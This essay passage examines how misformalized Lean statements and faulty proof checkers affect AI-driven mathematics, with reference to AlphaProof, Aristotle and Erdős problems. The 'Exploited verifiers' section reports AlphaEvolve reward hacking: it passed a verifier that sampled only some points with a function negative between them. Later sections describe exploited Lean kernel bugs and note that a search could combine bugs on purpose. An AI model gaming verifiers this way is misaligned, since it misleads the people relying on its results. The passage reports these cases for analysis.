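Trying to write a problem as a formal statement can expose a flaw in it. Feng and colleagues write that formal verification cannot help with flawed or misread problems, which is true of checking a finished proof. Problem 978 originally asked whether a polynomial f of degree k has infinitely many values that are "(k − 2)-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. Several attempts to put this into Lean showed that it needed more conditions. One is that k must be greater than 3, because for k = 3 the phrase would mean that no prime divides the value. Another is that no prime raised to the power k − 2 may divide every value of f, since otherwise the answer would trivially be no. The revised problem also excludes degrees that are powers of two.

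Epistemologists also added conditions one at a time, but mathematicians can automate the search for counterexamples. Provers such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly try to prove or disprove statements throughout the library. Firsching and colleagues report that inspecting the results mainly reveals misformalizations. AlphaProof also runs on new contributions before the maintainers accept them. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that a later system that combines AlphaProof with a language model was also effective at catching flawed formalizations. An unexpectedly easy proof gives the maintainers a reason to reread the statement.

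### Exploited verifiers

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, mostly searches for mathematical objects, not proofs. A language model writes variants of a program, a scoring program rates what each variant produces, and the best variants become the starting point for new ones. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems. In their conclusions, they describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions.

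Some loopholes came from verifiers that checked a condition at only some of the points where it had to hold. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the verifier tests it only at multiples of 1/1000. The function −sin²(1000πx) equals zero at all of those points and is negative everywhere between them, so it passes. Other loopholes came from cheap language models that gave unreliable answers. The search also sometimes drifted towards trivial solutions, so the researchers had to design verifiers that discouraged them.

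This is reward hacking, and it has a different cause from Aletheia's 50 misdirected solutions. AlphaEvolve searches for higher scores, so a function that dips below zero between the test points may score higher than every valid one. A proof of a fixed statement either passes or fails, and a flawed statement stands out only because it is easier to prove.

### Statements that hold up

Tsoukalas, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran the combined system, AlphaProof Nexus, on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, and it resolved 44. According to Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, people reviewed all 44 and found no misformalizations. If the review missed nothing, the true rate of misformalization could still be as high as about 7%, but not close to the four-fifths in the Erdős study.

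Both parts of the explanation for Aletheia's results predict this difference. Adamczewski notes that conjectures about integer sequences generally involve only integers and elementary operations, so there is less to get wrong than in statements that depend on long chains of definitions. Genuine success was also more common, at 9% of the conjectures compared with 2% of Aletheia's 700 problems.

Adamczewski then gave the same conjectures to general-purpose language models, and Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them. Adamczewski did not review the statements again, and thinks at least some are probably misformalized and that these are probably easier to resolve. A second proof checker rejected solutions to five conjectures because their Lean statements had an unusual defect.

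AlphaProof Nexus also resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, but the results were less clear-cut. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, trace the nine statements to seven problems and count four of these as unambiguously resolved. Another, problem 741, depends on the meaning of "density", the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. This share may keep fluctuating as one counts further, so mathematicians also define an upper density from its long-run highs and a lower density from its long-run lows. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the question for lower density is still open. Both proofs can be correct because the original question did not specify which kind of density it meant.

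Adamczewski and Bloom also built a benchmark that tests whether a strong search finds a gap wherever it looks. Bloom chose 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty. He reviewed the ones that software had translated into Lean, and where a problem was not well posed, he chose the question that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the conjectures, including a question Erdős first asked in 1931, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Bloom has written explanations of all five that treat them as solutions to the intended problems. The model also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the others and resolved none. If those 56 statements had contained easy loopholes, it would probably have found some.

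It also helps to write the statement before anyone has a proof. The Formal Conjectures library already contained a formal version of the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomials, when a counterexample appeared in July 2026, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the counterexample.

### Faults in the checker

A gap in the statement is different from a fault in the program that checks the proof. In September 2026 a security company found that the compiled code for one of Lean's text functions gave different results from the function's logical definition. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains how this mismatch was enough to "prove" the theorem. The theorem was stated correctly but the proof was worthless, which could be detected from Lean's list of the axioms it used.

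An earlier fault is more relevant to the question of luck. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, according to a postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kumar produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in the kernel itself. Running a second checker, written independently by other people, gives some protection because the two are unlikely to share a bug. But Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that Kumar also demonstrated a proof that exploited both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in a second checker.

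An ordinary mistaken proof would hardly ever hit both of these independent bugs by chance. Someone who wants a proof to pass both checkers can combine the bugs on purpose, and a search that rewarded passing both checkers might also combine them. In Gettier's story, by contrast, nothing rewards the second piece of luck.

### An assumption the proof did not need

Most of the misdirected proofs don't depend on coincidence. The case N = 1, the missing upper limit and the wrong kind of convolution would each allow the same easy solution every time, until somebody corrected the statement or explained the term. These proofs leave the intended question unanswered, so they belong with the plucked fowl, though they can be harder to recognize. N = 1 is clearly not what Green had in mind, but it took outside experts to spot the flaw in problem 75. Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest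 part of their work was determining whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem.

Problem 124 shows how uncertain the intention can be. On 30 November 2025 mathematicians began discussing a Lean proof of it by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, in a thread that Nguyễn (2025) opened, titled *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. Bloom explained there that Erdős had posed a harder version in a 1996 paper with three co-authors and an easier one in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. Aristotle had solved the easier one, and its proof seemed to have no bearing on the harder one. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have known the easy solution and miswritten the problem in 1997. But he also noted that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy solution, which is weak evidence that Erdős and his co-authors had overlooked it. The proof is a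 gap case if Erdős miswrote the problem, but it answers the question he asked if he overlooked the easy solution.

The Lean statement had a separate error. Early in the discussion, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warned that there seemed to be an issue with the statement and that somebody needed to confirm it before people got too excited. Firsching and colleagues report that it initially included an unintended assumption. A proof that relied on this assumption would not have settled even the easier version, but Aristotle's proof happened not to use it, so the easier version was solved.

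Someone who trusted the computer check without noticing the error would have been in much the same position as Smith. They would have believed, correctly and on good evidence, that the easier version was solved, but they would have reasoned from the false premise that the Lean statement matched it. This luck is less remarkable than Smith happening to have ten coins in his own pocket, since a short proof of an easy problem may often not need an extra assumption. The search also did not select for a proof that avoided the assumption, because a proof that relied on it would have passed the same check.
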